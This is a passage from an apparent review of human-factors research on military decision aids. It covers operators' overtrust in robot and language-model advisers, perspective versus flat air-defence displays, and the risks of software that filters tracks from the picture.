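The word "overtrust" in the title needs qualification. Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 on a scale of 100. If that is taken as their probability of being right, they should have expected even a flawless robot to disagree with them nearly half the time, so six disagreements in 12 trials gave them no reason for suspicion. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Given those beliefs, it made sense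 to defer. Their mistake was believing that the robot was competent, when their only evidence was its manner and how the experimenters had introduced it. Operators of newly installed software can easily be in the same position.

Making the robot more human changed rather little. In the first experiment, some participants sat opposite a life-size humanoid with a moving face and arms, and others saw the same figure projected on a screen. They reversed their decisions about equally often. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen:

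| Robot | Identifications reversed after it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 67.9% |
| Machine with cameras that spoke the same lines | 68.9% |
| Same machine, with its verdicts in a text box | 65.1% |

Speech added three to four percentage points, a statistically significant increase but small compared with the 65% that the text box achieved on its own. Giving the speaking agent a human shape added nothing further. The humanoid had a clearer effect on the confidence of participants who kept their own answer. They lost 10.6 points when they disagreed with the humanoid, compared with 7.1 points when they disagreed with the text box.

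Even the small difference between speech and text could be due to the voice, the robots' courtesy or the pressure they put on participants. The talking robots also reacted to each decision, with lines such as "Thank you for changing your mind", and objected when someone withdrew from a target that participant and robot had both called an enemy.

### Where the trust might come from

One explanation is that people attribute a mind to the software. They suppose that it sees the picture, understands it and means what it says. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that people apply social rules to computers, often without noticing, and later researchers extended the idea to trust. *The Mind in the Machine*, a study of a self-driving car, says that to test this explanation researchers have to vary how human the agent seems and measure how much of a mind people attribute to it. Otherwise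 they can't know whether seeming human led people to attribute a mind to the agent. The paper points out that Pak and colleagues had not measured this.

Holbrook and colleagues asked people to rate the robot's intelligence, and those who rated it higher reversed their decisions more often, which fits the explanation. But participants rated the humanoid no more intelligent than the others. It scored 4.00 out of 5, the talking machine 4.17 and the text-box version 3.97. Perceived intelligence may therefore explain why some people deferred more than others, but it can't explain why speech influenced people more than text did. Webb's Lund University thesis, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, also found that people attribute much the same kind of mind to artificial agents whatever they look like or do, and that trust depends more on performance than on human likeness.

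In a more direct test, researchers would give every operator the same avatar and messages, but tell half of them that the avatar reasons about the situation and the other half that it reads entries from a table. If the first group relied on it more, attributing a mind to the avatar would explain some of their reliance.

Politeness may also increase trust, even when the agent has no face. Pak and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller in which people trusted an automated aid more, and performed better, when it was patient and did not interrupt. But an aid that doesn't interrupt also leaves people free to concentrate, which could improve their performance without any change in trust. To separate the effect of courtesy from that of fewer interruptions, researchers could deliver messages at the same points in a task and vary only how courteous the wording is.

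People may also mistake fluency for competence. Someone who explains a subject smoothly often does understand it, so listeners have some reason to rely on fluency. But a language model can write equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong. If fluency is the cause, polishing a wrong message should raise acceptance about as much as polishing a right one, even in plain text. The effect should also shrink once operators can see how often the agent has been right.

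People can absorb information from a source they don't trust. *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, reports two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details. The statement supposedly came from a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's appearance made no difference to how far the false details misled people, even when the researchers drew people's attention to how much they trusted the robot. An operator who finds an avatar creepy may still remember events as the avatar described them.

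### How sure the agent sounds

The best evidence about fluency comes from studies of text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 people online in the United States for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the first set of experiments, participants read a language model's answer to a question with its usual explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see.

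The researchers paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often the correct answer had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer in 75–78% of pairs, but the readers' confidence was higher in only 59–60%. The models' internal states therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

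Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in answers of three lengths. Readers' confidence followed the wording, even though the researchers assigned it regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and in short ones than in a bare statement, but the long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong (54%, against 57% for the bare statement). This comes close to showing directly that people mistake fluency for competence, and it supports the worry that the rotating templates of DSTO's advisers could mislead listeners.

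Readers' estimates were noticeably more accurate in the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. The researchers found this by re-analysing answers they had already collected, so nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. Participants also did no better on the multiple-choice questions in these cases. Most had no specialist knowledge. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed they were right only 33% of the time. An accurate statement of uncertainty should help an operator who can consult another sensor or a colleague, but it can't do much for one who has no other source of information.

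The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Newer models get far more of such questions right, so an uncritical reader would be misled less often, but the remaining errors would be just as well written. The way people respond to "I am sure" has probably changed much less than the models have.

An agent's use of "I" may affect how much people trust it. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. In an experiment that Michelle Cohn and colleagues reported the same year, 2,165 people rated a chat system's information as more accurate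 when the system spoke the text as well as displaying it. A human-like manner can therefore make warnings more effective and unfounded statements more convincing.

### A voice that signals doubt

The designers of ENGAGE hoped that an avatar's manner could show how sure it was. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested a version of this idea with a voice. They asked 98 students, 93 of whom they kept in the analysis, to classify 96 ships and their headings through a simulated submarine periscope. A software adviser called SAM was right half the time: always in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot's face or a camera lens. It spoke in one of three ways:

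- **Monotone:** the voice never rose or fell.
- **Random:** the voice rose and fell without any meaning.
- **Meaningful:** the voice fell on correct information and rose on whichever part of the advice was wrong, the type of ship or its heading.

To measure calibration, the researchers used a standard score called d′:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of zero means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The students scored 2.06 with the monotone voice, 2.16 with the random one and 4.54 with the meaningful one. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, a score of 2.06 would mean accepting roughly 85% of the correct advice and 15% of the wrong advice, and a score of 4.54 would mean accepting roughly 99% and 1%. The face made almost no difference.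 The average score was 3.06 with the robot's face and 2.87 with the lens, and people's trust ratings were identical.

This is the best case for human likeness. People already know what a rising tone suggests, so the students needed only brief practice. Students who heard the meaningful voice also improved between the first and last 16 ships, while those who heard the random voice did not, which suggests that the first group was learning how the software behaved. Carter and colleagues describe a similar result from another study, in which a cartoon figure shrugged when a semi-automated car was uncertain. The figure made people's trust better calibrated and their responses faster.

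But SAM's voice signaled every mistake. No real classifier can detect its own errors that reliably, and a tone that was wrong one time in five would help much less. Carter and colleagues also didn't show anyone the same signal as a written label, so it remains unclear whether a rising tone works better than the word "uncertain" beside the ship.

### After a mistake

People often stop using a machine after they see it make a mistake, even if it is still better than they are. They may be slower to give up on a human-like agent. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell more slowly when the agent was more human-like. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024)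 summarises the earlier work as also finding that people trusted the human-like agents less at the start. A common explanation is that people expect a computer to be nearly perfect and are let down when it isn't, whereas they expect humans to make mistakes and forgive them.

de Visser and colleagues call this slower fall "trust resilience", which sounds like a good thing. But the advice in their experiments really was getting worse, so trust ought to have fallen. Resilience would have been an improvement only if people had otherwise lost too much trust in the plain computer.

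Gall and Stanton's own experiment gives an example of too little reliance. They recruited people through a Facebook advertisement and analysed data from 31 of them. The participants guided aircraft past a danger zone with advice from software teammates. These teammates wore army green and one to three stars, but the participants were not a military sample. The human-like teammates had a face and greeted people aloud, while the machine-like ones were silent. Both kinds gave 10% false positives and 10% false negatives.

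Participants accepted 1,688 of 8,195 recommendations, or about 21%. The odds of accepting a recommendation were about a third lower when it came from a machine-like teammate rather than a human-like one. In the statistical model's baseline case, that is a drop from about 31% to 23%. When people reject this much mostly sound advice, an agent that leads them to accept a little more probably helps them. However, the analysis treats thousands of decisions by 31 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. The findings about rank are even less certain, because participants did not see the three-star teammates as leaders.

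Whether it is reasonable to forgive an adviser's errors depends on how many it makes in a row. Suppose an adviser is normally right 90% of the time, and an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that jamming has reduced this to 50%. By Bayes' rule, one error raises that chance to about 5%. Switching the adviser off at that point would be an overreaction, so an avatar that keeps the operator from doing so is useful. A second error in a row raises the chance to 20% and a third to 56%, so an operator who is still forgiving after three errors is relying on software that is probably now right only half the time.

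The right response also depends on how much harm the next error could do. If the adviser misnames a ship that is already in port, the operator can correct it and carry on, but if it labels an airliner hostile, a 5% chance that something has gone wrong is ample reason to stop and check.

Steadier trust therefore helps most when the software's reliability is known and stable, and when operators might otherwise abandon it over an isolated, harmless error. Such trust becomes dangerous when conditions change, or when operators seldom find out that the software was wrong, as in Holbrook's drone simulation. Replacing the language model, as the Pentagon did in Maven, changes the conditions, and keeping the same avatar face would make the replacement harder to notice. A clear notice of the change and some practice cases with known answers would give operators a reason to reassess how much to trust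 the new model.

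## When does a three-dimensional display help, and when does it mislead?

Operators can come to trust a lifelike picture much as they do a fluent voice, even where the software has filled in details that no sensor measured. Most of the experiments on three-dimensional displays for headquarters used perspective displays, which show the land from an oblique angle. People usually understood the shape of the land better from these displays but judged exact positions better from a flat map, and the geometry of the two views explains a good part of this difference.

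### What an oblique view leaves out

A real or simulated camera projects everything along a line of sight onto the same point, so the image doesn't show how far away each thing is along that line. A flat map loses altitude in the same way, because its lines of sight run straight down and an aircraft shares a point with the village beneath it. But positions on the ground stay exact, and a number beside the aircraft's symbol can give its altitude.

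An oblique view splits the loss between depth and height. Suppose the simulated camera looks down at an angle θ to the ground, from so far away that its lines of sight are practically parallel. Take an object at altitude h that is a distance y farther from the viewer than a village. On the screen it appears above the village by

s = y sin θ + h cos θ

At 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so 10 km of ground running away from the viewer takes up only as much of the screen as 5 km running across it. An aircraft 10 km above the village appears 8.7 km above it on that scale. So does the ground 17.3 km beyond the village, because h / tan θ = 10 / 0.577 = 17.3. A second aircraft, 5 km up and 8.7 km beyond the village, lands on the same point as well. A steeper view reduces the overlap but also flattens the altitude:

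| Camera angle | 10 km of ground depth appears as | 10 km of altitude appears as | Ground behind an aircraft at 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5.0 km | 8.7 km | 17.3 km beyond it |
| 45° | 7.1 km | 7.1 km | 10.0 km beyond it |
| 60° | 8.7 km | 5.0 km | 5.8 km beyond it |
| 90° (flat map) | 10.0 km | 0 km | directly beneath it |

Smallman, St. John and Cowen (2002), in *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control*, give the usual viewing angle as 25 to 45 degrees, where the overlap between the effects of altitude and distance on a symbol's screen position is large. An error in altitude can therefore also make an aircraft appear to be in the wrong place. If a radar overestimates the altitude by 1 km, a 30-degree view moves the symbol up the screen as far as if the aircraft had flown 1.7 km away from the viewer. On a flat map, the same error changes only the altitude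 reading and not the symbol's position.

In true perspective, the lines of sight meet at the camera, which adds a distortion. If one square of a ground grid is twice as far away as another, it looks half as wide but only about a quarter as deep. People don't allow for this. Smallman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants adjusted ten posts scattered around a scene to match the length of a reference post. Participants underestimated how much the view had compressed depth and overestimated how much it had compressed height. They matched lengths correctly in both ground directions only when they viewed the scene from directly above.

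Designers can restore the missing information with drop lines or a second view, but both give the operator more work. A drop line runs vertically from an aircraft to the ground. Its foot shows the aircraft's position and its length shows the altitude, which removes the ambiguity. But a hundred aircraft need a hundred lines, and the operator has to work out which line belongs to which aircraft. A second view from another direction, such as a plain map, also works, but it takes up space and the operator has to find the same aircraft again in it.

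Rotating the scene gives the operator more views, one after another. If the operator swings the camera round to the opposite side, the aircraft and the point on the ground that had lined up with it move apart on the screen, by a distance equal to 17.3 km of ground measured across the screen. But rotating takes time, and north is no longer at the top of the screen.

### The Navy's air-defence prototype

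The US Navy had good reason to want displays that showed altitude directly. In the early 1990s, a ship's air-defence officer typically watched a flat, single-colour plot that could hold more than 100 aircraft. To find one aircraft's altitude, the officer had to select its symbol with a trackball, press a button and read a text box. To tell whether it was climbing or diving, the officer had to keep checking the altitude for changes.

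In 1994 Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, in *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, described an alternative they were building at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The display drew the Earth as a sphere with mountains and valleys, and each aircraft as a small realistic model that tilted when the aircraft climbed or descended. A shadow directly beneath the model marked the aircraft's position over the ground, and a line from the shadow showed its heading and speed. The officer could also switch on ruled altitude lines and view the scene from any point above the surface. Dennehy and colleagues thought the shadows would usually be enough, because the altitude lines added clutter.

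They expected the display to require "minimal interpretive effort", because people deal with a three-dimensional world all the time. They cited a study by Stephen Ellis and colleagues in which airline pilots had twice as much difficulty with altitude when it appeared as text on a flat map as when it was part of a perspective view. They acknowledged that the result did not apply directly to their display, because the two perspective displays differed. By 2002 the work had led to a larger system for planning and running the air defence of a whole theatre of operations, described in *The Prototype Area Air Defense Commander Capability* (Prosser, Dennehy and colleagues, 2002).

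Naval personnel saw promise in such displays. Eddy, Kribs and Cowen (1999), in *Cognitive and Behavioral Task Implications for Three-Dimensional Displays*, interviewed officers, instructors and operators, and concluded that three dimensions could help with air defence, landing troops, and locating mines and submarines. The study collected opinions and did not measure performance. One respondent wrote that "we hate digital readouts" because they take longer to read and don't tell a story. That complaint is about numbers, so a designer could also address it on a flat map.

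### Shape and position

St. John, Oonk and Cowen (2000), in *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain*, cited six studies in which a perspective view did better, three in which a flat view did better and one with roughly equal results. They suspected that the results differed because the studies had given people different tasks. A perspective view should help people understand an object's shape, because it combines all three dimensions in one image, but it should hinder precise judgments of relative position, because it distorts distances and angles.

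St. John and Cowen had tested this idea with simple blocks in 1999. Participants saw either a perspective view of a block or a set of flat views, and picked out the matching block from three real ones on a table. They were faster and more accurate with the perspective view. Then they saw a ball floating above a block and had to say which cube lay directly beneath it. The perspective version needed two oblique views to make this possible, while the flat version had top, front and side views. Participants were far faster with the flat views, and both faster and more accurate with them when counting the moves up, east and north from a marked cube to the ball.

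The counting task also tests a rival theory, the "proximity compatibility principle", which *Combining 2D and 3D Views* contrasts with the account of St. John and colleagues. Under this principle, a three-dimensional display should help whenever a task requires people to combine several dimensions. Counting the moves to the ball required all three, yet people did better with the flat views. Which display works better seems to depend on how precise the answer has to be.

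The right angles and equal sides of blocks help people correct for perspective, but real land has neither. St. John and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 13 pieces of American terrain, each 7 by 9 miles. They showed each piece as a shaded scene from 45 degrees, as a shaded scene from directly above, and as a map with coloured contour lines.

In the first experiment, 18 engineering-company employees and students imagined standing at the centre of the map, looking towards one corner, and chose the matching ground-level view from four pictures. They were faster with either shaded scene than with the contour map. The report's summary says they were also more accurate with the 45-degree scene, but that difference fell short of statistical significance.

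The shaded view from directly above did as well as the oblique one, so the shading may have helped more than the angle. If so, a designer could add shaded hills to a flat map and keep exact ground positions. However, St. John and colleagues explain that if the simulated sun is directly overhead, the same feature could pass for a ridge or a canyon.

In the second experiment, students judged whether someone standing at point A could see point B. The researchers recruited 27, though the published statistics imply that they analysed 24. Students were faster with the 45-degree scene than with the contour map, but not significantly more accurate. In the third, 27 civilians from a military research centre judged which of two points was higher, and were more accurate with the contour map. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the contours were coloured in spectrum order, from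 purple for the lowest ground to red for the highest. Participants could compare two colours without judging position, and a designer could add the same colours to an oblique scene.

A more realistic task combined the two demands. Participants had to place a chain of antennas across hilly country, each out of sight of enemy units. Smallman and colleagues report that people did better with the flat map, probably because they spent most of their time on exact placement. In a follow-up, participants only had to choose the most promising of three routes, and they were much faster with the perspective view.

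The team derived an "orient and operate" rule from this, in which people use the oblique view to get to know the ground, then switch to the flat view to measure and place things. Participants did best with both views side by side, but the gain was small, and the researchers thought people lost time finding their place again as they moved between the views. The Army's Battlespace Visualization and Interaction platform offers both views, so it could support the switch from oblique to flat.

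Research outside the military has found similar results. *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays* reports that three-dimensional views can be very effective for approximate positioning if the scene has cues such as shadows. They worked poorly for precise positioning, except perhaps with a good viewing angle or a measuring tool, and some displays that combined flat and three-dimensional views worked better.

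### Realistic icons and military symbols

The Navy prototype changed both the symbols and the viewpoint. *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons* (Smallman, Oonk and colleagues, 2001) tested each change separately. Each of four groups of eight students saw either standard military symbols or small realistic models, in either a flat or a 45-degree view. Each picture held 48 tracks, and the students had to find six with a given property, such as six fighters or six aircraft heading north-east.

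Realistic models in the oblique view did worst by a wide margin. When students looked for a particular type of ship or aircraft there, more than 20% of their choices were wrong. Many warships look alike, as do many aircraft, so accurate models of them are hard to tell apart, but a designer can make abstract symbols as distinct as necessary.

For heading, the error rate with models in the oblique view was over 36%, compared with an average of about 2% in the other three groups. An aircraft flying level to the north-east could look as if it were climbing towards the east. But this comparison exaggerates the harm done by perspective, because the course lines in the oblique view showed heading differently for models and symbols. The models' lines followed the perspective of the scene, while the symbols' lines pointed as they would on an ordinary map, with north at the top. On the flat map, students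 found headings about five seconds faster with the models than with the symbols, because the whole aircraft pointed the way it was going.

Smallman and colleagues gave a flat and a perspective display the same vertical posts, whose length showed altitude and whose arrows showed climb or descent. Students then found aircraft at a given altitude equally fast on both, although altitude was supposed to be the perspective display's major strength. In a 1997 experiment by Baumann, Blanksteen and Dennehy, people had picked out descending aircraft faster on the perspective display, but the flat display gave the rate of descent as a number, and only after the operator had selected the aircraft.

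In a second experiment with 32 other students, the researchers varied how people obtained the information. Having to point at each aircraft to reveal its altitude or climb added 11.6 seconds to a search, and using numbers instead of posts added 2.4 seconds. When the codes were equivalent, students were 4.4 seconds faster with symbols on a flat map than with models in perspective. That comparison changed both the symbols and the view, so it doesn't prove the flat view is faster. But the perspective display's earlier advantage evidently came from keeping altitude visible.

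The team also tested whether a realistic scene helps operators grasp the situation quickly. *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays*, from around 1999, describes the experiment, in which three groups of 13 people watched a nine-minute air-defence scenario. One group saw realistic models in perspective, another saw them on a flat map, and the third saw symbols on a flat map. Every 30 seconds the scenario stopped and participants had to recall details of four randomly chosen tracks.

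Recall improved fastest with the perspective display, but it started at a third of the level for the flat map with symbols and took four minutes to catch up. An airliner flies about 60 km in that time, so the delay is a serious weakness for an officer who has just taken over a console, though it matters less on a long watch. The perspective display had an advantage for details that its models showed openly but the flat displays put in pop-up boxes. That advantage again came from the coding. The test covered only perception, the first level of situational awareness.

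Most of this evidence came from students and rather sparse scenes. Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues, in *Building Situation Awareness*, a study from 2002, tested 45 people, most of them on active duty in the Navy, with 296 tracks and markers in the Arabian Gulf. They used a desktop version of the Johns Hopkins display, with drop lines and a vertical scale stretched tenfold. They compared it with flat maps showing either the standard military symbols or the Navy's older symbols, which indicated allegiance but not the exact type of ship or aircraft. Each display had nine users, apart from those in two further groups who tried a different position for the text box. The average times with the text box in a fixed place were:

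| Task | Models in perspective | Standard symbols, flat | Older symbols, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find airliners over water below 25,000 feet | 80.0 s | 92.3 s | 112.7 s |
| Find friendly aircraft that don't answer the friend-or-foe query | 54.3 s | 41.7 s | 40.8 s |
| Find neutral tankers | 93.1 s | 32.7 s | 86.9 s |
| Count suspect fighters | 25.1 s | 13.2 s | 27.2 s |

In the altitude task, the perspective display was fastest, but the difference was not statistically significant. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Winters and colleagues suspect that the drop lines of 94 aircraft were too tangled to follow. Participants had to find the foot of each line to tell whether an aircraft was over water, which the flat map showed directly.

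Searches for friendly aircraft were significantly slower with the perspective display, even though all the displays gave the same information for that task. The tanker result is weak evidence about the effect of three dimensions, because the standard symbols carried a two-letter code for tankers while the perspective display used one model for all neutral ships.

Three of the nine people who counted fighters with the perspective display got the wrong total because they each included a reconnaissance aircraft built on the same airframe as a fighter. The model accurately showed the aircraft's appearance, but the officer needed to know its role.

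Dennehy and colleagues had counted on officers moving the prototype's viewpoint to resolve ambiguities, but these experiments didn't allow it. Winters and colleagues kept the viewpoint fixed because learning the controls would have taken too much training and the software didn't move smoothly. The terrain and search experiments used still pictures. Current software can rotate a large scene smoothly, so an experienced operator might well do better today than these results suggest. However, the time spent rotating the scene would still be a disadvantage, and better graphics won't make two similar warships look different.

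### Why people prefer the realistic version

In the Navy team's tests, people rated the realistic models above the symbols and expected the models to help them more, but they identified tracks better with the symbols. Smallman and St. John (2005) called this attitude "naive realism". They found the same mismatch between preference and performance with tools for noticing changes on a screen.

They trace the attitude to the mistaken idea that the eyes simply copy the world into the head. The brain guesses a good deal. For instance, it assumes that light comes from above, which is why bumps in a picture look like dents when someone turns the picture upside down. Because seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, a designer can overlook this guesswork and conclude that a more faithful image must be easier to understand.

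People judge distance well within arm's reach, where they constantly correct themselves by touching and moving things. Farther away, their errors grow and can persist because they rarely discover them. In one large sample of drawings by psychology students, 71% wrongly showed depth shrinking with distance at the same rate as width. A perspective display of a battlefield shows the distances people judge worst and gives them no feedback on their estimates.

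The naive realism argument has limits, some of which Smallman and St. John point out themselves. An operator may want a realistic display because they fear designers will leave out something important, and that fear is reasonable given how much filtering software removes. Realism can also be part of the task, as when firefighters train in smoke, heat and noise. The preference for realism isn't always wrong either, since the same team found that people understand the shape of land better from a perspective view.

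The reason people prefer realism is also less certain than the preference itself. They may have a mistaken theory of vision, or they may like anything that looks new and expensive. *Naïve Realism* (2011) later reported two experiments in which participants laid a concealed route across realistic terrain and said which display they thought would work best. They generally wanted more realism than they needed, and a less detailed scene made the overall layout clearer.

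People with good spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, but those with poor spatial ability did so only when the researchers gave them explicit feedback on their performance. Preferences can therefore change, so a headquarters should let its staff use each display and show them their scores before asking which one they like.

A display can combine a realistic picture with a symbol. Smallman and his colleagues put the inner part of a military symbol, such as the letter for a fighter, inside a simplified aircraft outline that turns with the aircraft's heading. When people searched by type, allegiance, heading or whether an object was a ship or an aircraft, this hybrid did at least as well in speed or errors as symbols and models.

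### Stereoscopic screens, headsets and sand tables

A stereoscopic display shows each eye a slightly different image, which gives the viewer a second view without a second window. Two objects that line up for the left eye do not line up for the right. In *What is 3D good for?*, McIntire, Havig and Geiselman (2012) reviewed how people perform with such displays and found that they did better than with perspective on a flat screen at judging distances, finding camouflaged objects, moving objects and navigating. Stereoscopic displays could also improve people's understanding and memory of a scene.

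The benefits were small or absent when the task was simple, when it didn't need depth, or when the picture already had other strong depth cues. A map with altitude posts may well be such a case. McIntire and colleagues also warn of eyestrain, headache and nausea, which may affect as many as 25% to 50% of people. One cause is that the eyes turn towards where an object seems to be but have to focus on the screen. Volumetric displays, which light up points inside a real volume, avoid this conflict, but the whole scene has to fit inside the device.

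Stereoscopic depth is also rather coarse at the scale of an air-defence picture. For a viewer whose eyes are 6.5 cm apart and 70 cm from the screen, a point appears 1 cm behind the screen when the software shifts it by only 0.9 mm between the two images. If pixels are a quarter of a millimetre wide, one pixel of shift corresponds to nearly 3 mm of depth. In a scene half a metre across that represents 900 km of airspace, about the width shown in the Navy test, that depth represents roughly 5 km, or half the cruising altitude of an airliner. Smoothing the edges of objects and stretching the vertical scale can both improve the precision, but the operator will still need a number to read an exact altitude.

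Headsets should be assessed separately because they also follow the wearer's movements. An officer can lean to one side and see two overlapping aircraft separate, without learning any controls. If the software places the battlefield on a virtual sand table about a metre across, most of it lies within or close to arm's reach. People judge distance well at that range, according to Smallman and St. John. This is a good reason to try headsets, but it is inferred from experiments on vision. An officer can't touch a virtual hill, so some of the feedback that normally keeps such judgments accurate would be missing.

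The US Army is exploring this approach. Brawner (2024), in *Moving to Advanced Research on Human Machine Interface Design*, describes early work that combines headsets, projections on the floor and sand tables with augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on real objects. One proposal is to adapt what a headset shows to where the wearer is looking and how fast new information arrives. Brawner gives no measurements of how well soldiers perform with these displays.

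In the 1997 comparison, the map did worse because it hid the altitude. Any test of such a headset against a map should therefore give the map the same symbols, altitude posts and shaded hills as the headset, and let operators move the viewpoint freely. The trial should also last long enough for discomfort to appear, since a display that works well for ten minutes may be no use on an eight-hour watch.

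| Task | Better view | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the shape of terrain | Perspective, or a shaded view from above | St. John and colleagues |
| Choose a promising route | Perspective | Smallman and colleagues, 2002 |
| Place equipment or judge relative position exactly | Flat map | Smallman and colleagues, 2002 |
| Identify a ship or aircraft | Abstract symbols, preferably on a flat map | Smallman and colleagues, 2001 |
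| Compare altitudes of aircraft | Either, if posts show the altitude openly | Smallman and colleagues, 2001 |
| Plan a route, then place things along it | Both views together, with a small gain | Smallman and colleagues, 2002 |
| Find camouflaged objects or judge depth with few other cues | Stereoscopic | McIntire and colleagues |

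## What does the operator miss when software filters the picture?

Better symbols and viewpoints offer limited help when a screen holds hundreds of tracks, as it did in the Navy's 2002 test, so designers also use software to select which ones need attention. This filtering usually helps operators find what they are looking for, but it can also hide the track they most need to see, and they are then unlikely to discover the mistake.

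### Five kinds of filter

Software can filter a picture by removing, dimming, grouping, ranking or highlighting tracks. All five methods can use the same threat scores, but they differ in how easily an operator can notice a wrong score.

| Method | What happens to a low-scoring track | How the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | It disappears from the screen | Switch the filter off or open a list of hidden tracks |
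| Dimming | Its symbol fades but keeps moving | Look at it or select it |
| Grouping | It merges into one symbol, such as "12 airliners" | Open the group |
| Ranking | It drops down a list | Scroll down |
| Highlighting | Nothing, but other tracks gain a box or a brighter colour | Look at it, as before |

An operator who knows the area can still notice a dimmed aircraft leaving its airway, but not one the software has removed. Grouping hides movement within the group unless the software splits off any member that behaves differently. Ranking also removes tracks from view when the list is longer than the screen. If 12 lines fit, the operator can't see the thirteenth track, even if its score was almost the same as the twelfth's.

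A written summary both groups information and removes it. The phrase "normal civil traffic along the coast" might stand for 40 tracks without showing any of them. The one-page briefs that officials reportedly compiled with Maven's language models filter information in this way. A reader can check a sentence in a summary only if it links back to the tracks or reports behind it.

### Two hundred tracks and one hidden threat

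In an invented example, a sector holds 200 tracks, 10 of them threats. A filter leaves 47 tracks on the screen, of which 9 are threats and 38 are harmless. The operator has far fewer tracks to search, and because threats make up 19% of them instead of 5%, finds a threat almost four times as often per track examined.

Suppose an operator who faces all 200 tracks has a 70% chance of spotting any given threat in time, and a 95% chance for threats among the 47. On average, the operator finds 7 of the 10 threats without the filter and about 8.6 (0.95 × 9) with it. If a trial reported only the average, the filter would look like a clear success.

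The chance of detecting the hidden threat, however, has fallen from 70% to almost zero. An operator who calls up 10 of the 153 hidden tracks at random has a 6.5% chance of including the threat. For an even chance, the operator would need to check 77 tracks, which takes more than six minutes at five seconds each. About 14 in 15 of the 10-track checks turn up nothing wrong, so an operator who checks conscientiously will mostly learn to trust the filter.

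A second operator doesn't solve the problem if both watch the same filtered display, because both miss any threat the filter hides. If the two searched the full picture independently, at least one of them would find a given threat 91% of the time.

Whether the filter is still worth having depends on which threat it hides. If all ten are equally dangerous, it roughly halves the harm, because the operator misses 1.45 threats on average instead of 3. Now let the hidden threat be w times as dangerous as each of the others. The expected harm is then

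without the filter: 9 × 0.30 + 0.30w

with the filter: 9 × 0.05 + w

The two are equal when w is about 3.2. If the hidden threat is more dangerous than that, the filter does more harm than good, even though it raises the average detection rate.

A filter's mistakes are rarely random, because a classifier trained on past attacks tends to recognise attacks that resemble them. Suppose the nine threats it kept were all of familiar kinds and the one it hid was new. The filter would then catch every familiar threat and no new ones, and its 90% success rate would hold only while one threat in ten was new. If 3 of the 10 threats were new, the filter would leave 7, and the operator would find 6.65 of them on average, slightly fewer than without any filter. With 5 new threats, the operator would find 4.75.

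This optimistically assumes that an unaided operator spots new threats as readily as familiar ones. But an operator can at least wonder about an odd-looking track that is still on the screen. An opponent may also work out what the filter hides. If it hides any aircraft that keeps to a civil airway and answers queries, an attacker has a strong incentive to do both.

### Dimming tracks in an air-defence task

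The best evidence for filtering comes from *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005). In a realistic simulation, 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded airspace and responded to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25%, compared with a display that showed everything equally brightly. It helped most with threats in more peripheral locations, which people are most likely to overlook. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred it.

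The users also spot-checked the algorithm's ratings, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. So they gained speed but still judged the threats themselves.

It is unclear how far this result applies to other systems. The users could spot-check a dimmed aircraft because it was still on the screen, so the study offers little support for a filter that removes tracks. The 27 users were also experts, and many of Maven's users presumably have less experience. The algorithm worked by rules of thumb, and someone who knows that a rule weighs speed and heading, for example, can guess when it will go wrong. A trained neural network's mistakes are harder to anticipate. The study's overall comparison of threat judgments could also miss rare errors, because a single wrongly dimmed aircraft among many would hardly change the result.

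### Changes during an interruption

Operators also miss changes that happen while they are looking away. An officer who turns back to the map after a two-minute conversation sees where every aircraft is now, but not which ones have just descended or left their airways.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, a study by St. John, Smallman and Manes from the same year, compared several remedies. Thirty-five members of the public each used one of five versions of a display with about 50 aircraft. They had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft crossing a range ring towards the ship. In each 15-minute scenario the screen went blank five times, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

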